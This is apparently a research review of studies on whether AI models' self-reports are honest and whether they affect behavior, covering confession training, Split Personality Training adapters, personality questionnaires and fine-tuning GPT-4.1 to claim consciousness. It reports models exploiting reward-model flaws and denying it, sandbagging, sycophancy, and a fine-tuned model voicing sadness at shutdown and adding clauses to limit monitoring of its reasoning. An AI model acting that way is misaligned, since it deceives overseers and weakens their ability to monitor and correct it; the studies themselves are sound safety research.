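*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same judge could reward tricks in a model's answers but honesty in its confessions. If an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 10 percent of the time and a trick fools the judge 50 percent of the time, the trick earns more reward. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one is easy to verify because it can point to the evidence. Honest confessions earn more than false ones as long as they convince the judge more than half the time. This depends on admissions being easier to check than denials, which may not hold for every kind of misbehavior.

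The same researchers compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective, rather than that it was unsure, as it had often said before. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. Most of the apparent failures to confess on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored high.

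A confession, like any explanation given after the act, can affect only what the model does next. The honesty reward doesn't depend on whether the model's next attempt improves. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

### A report that the model never sees

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could still affect the answers indirectly. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Software keeps the adapter off while the model answers, switches it on to produce a review of the answer, and deletes the review before the conversation continues.

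They tested it on a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. One invented flaw was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries.

| Reviewer | Bad responses detected | Clean responses recognized |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
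| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The reviews often named the specific flaw the model had exploited. Dietz and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to knowledge that outside reviewers lack. But the ordinary Llama had not been trained to write reviews and had never learned about the invented flaws. A copy of the trained model might recognize those flaws equally well in another model's response.

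In one variant of the method, the adapter read the same activations the model had when it answered. This variant was 85 to 87 percent accurate overall, compared with 96 percent for the version that reprocessed the conversation with the adapter on. High accuracy therefore did not require the original activations, although the researchers trained each variant only once.

In either case, the review is accurate and can't affect the model's behavior, because the software never lets the model read it.

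### Rewarding honesty and rewarding use

The search example shows how the two training goals interact. There, the model follows its report with probability q, the report recommends the right decision with probability p, and acting directly is right with probability d. Suppose developers add a reward of λp for accurate reports. The derivatives become

dJ/dp = q + λ
dJ/dq = p − d

The honesty reward improves the report even if the model never follows it, but it adds nothing to the reward for following it.

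An honesty reward can still help indirectly. With p = 0.6, d = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the report stopped improving near p = 0.68 when there was no honesty reward. With an honesty reward of λ = 0.1, p reaches 0.8 by the time q falls to zero, and then keeps rising. Once p passes 0.9, following the report starts to help, and the model ends up always following a fully reliable report.

This works only if the report can become more reliable than the direct route. If both depend on the same internal signal and neither can be right more than 90 percent of the time, q stays at zero, and training produces an honest report that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

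### Personality questionnaires

Ordinary post-training also shapes what models write about their personalities. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave standard questionnaires to six models before and after post-training. After it, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less when the researchers repeated the questions, and their traits correlated with each other more as they do in people.

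The researchers then tested 12 post-trained models on tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24 percent of the links between a self-rated trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The share was higher for larger models, at 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

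The 52 percent figure measures how much the models resemble people, which is not quite the same as whether their self-reports predict their behavior. A model whose self-rated caution reliably went with more risk-taking would count as a mismatch, but its self-reports would still help predict its behavior.

A second experiment comes closer to testing effects. Han and colleagues put a personality description in the prompt, such as that of an agreeable person, without changing the weights. They then calculated how well a model's scores predicted whether the description was present. In their main results, each standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03, and by at most about 1.4 across their three versions of the description. A description of self-control likewise changed the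 models' self-ratings but did not reliably change how much risk they took.

The researchers supplied the descriptions, so they were not self-reports. But the descriptions were in the context, so later processing could use them just as it could use a self-report. They greatly changed what the models wrote about themselves but hardly changed how the models behaved.

### Training a model to claim consciousness

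GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley et al., 2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it says it is conscious and has feelings, while still calling itself an AI. The paper then tested the model for 20 preferences that the examples had not mentioned.

The fine-tuned model's outputs sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. They also expressed dislike of people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for lasting memory and more independence, and the view that AI systems deserve moral consideration. They showed no clear change in desire for a physical body. The outputs of two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less.

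Some of the changes affected the model's actions. When a simulated user invited the model to contribute to a proposal for analyzing models' reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses to limit the surveillance. It acted on its new preferences only when a prompt invited it to, and otherwise remained cooperative, even on tasks that it said conflicted with those preferences.

Changes to the model's shared weights could make it both claim to be conscious and protect its privacy, so these results don't show that writing "I am conscious" causes the privacy-protecting behavior. In human writing, conscious characters usually want to survive and keep their thoughts private, so weight changes that make the claim more likely could make those preferences more likely too. The model could then add a privacy clause even in a conversation where it had never mentioned consciousness.

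Perez and Long describe another way that training a model on a report could change what the report describes. If developers reward a model both for claiming a preference and for telling the truth, only a model that has the preference can earn both rewards, so training would create the preference. GPT-4.1's earlier training may have included some pressure toward truthfulness, but the experiment did not test whether this contributed to the result.

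Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used reinforcement learning to change what five small models wrote about their feelings. The reward favored answers that expressed feelings, intentions and a wish to continue existing. They also trained a twin of each model from the same starting point with the reward reversed. One Qwen model answered yes when asked whether it was anxious about its existence ending, while its twin answered that it had no feelings.

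The twins' scores on standard benchmarks mostly differed little, so completely reversing what the models said about themselves had little effect on their general abilities. The models trained to express feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of common misconceptions. When users offered opinions about the answer, those models answered correctly 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more often, though some of these increases were no larger than the variation between training runs. But the benchmarks contained no task in which a wish to survive could influence a decision, so the results don't conflict with those of Chua and colleagues.

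### Testing the claim itself

To test whether the model's claim to be conscious affects its behavior, researchers would keep the weights fixed and change only the conversation. A user could ask the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 whether it is conscious, then ask it to work on the monitoring proposal. The model would answer yes in some runs and no in others, and in a third group the researchers would delete the exchange. If the model added privacy clauses equally often in all three groups, the claim would have no effect on that behavior, and the changed weights would explain it. Running the same test on the original GPT-4.1 would show whether the claim has any effect without the fine-tuning.

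Researchers could compare runs in which the model happened to output "yes" with runs in which it happened to output "no" to the same prompt, which would avoid inserting a "no" that the model might disown.

Chua and colleagues also gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt telling it to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences generally moved in the same directions as after fine-tuning, but much further, so words in the context can produce these preferences without any change in the weights. Unlike a model's own "yes" to a question, however, the prompt was an instruction to play a part, which encourages the model to adopt whatever preferences fit that part.

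Most of the evaluations also measured what the models said they preferred, so they show one kind of self-report affecting another. In Han and colleagues' work, descriptions changed self-ratings far more than behavior, and the same could be true here. A test of the claim should count the clauses the model adds to the proposal rather than rely on the opinions it expresses.

Chua has also suggested running the experiment in reverse, by training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and then asking whether it is conscious. If the model started claiming to be, the preference would have come first, so the claim could not have caused it.
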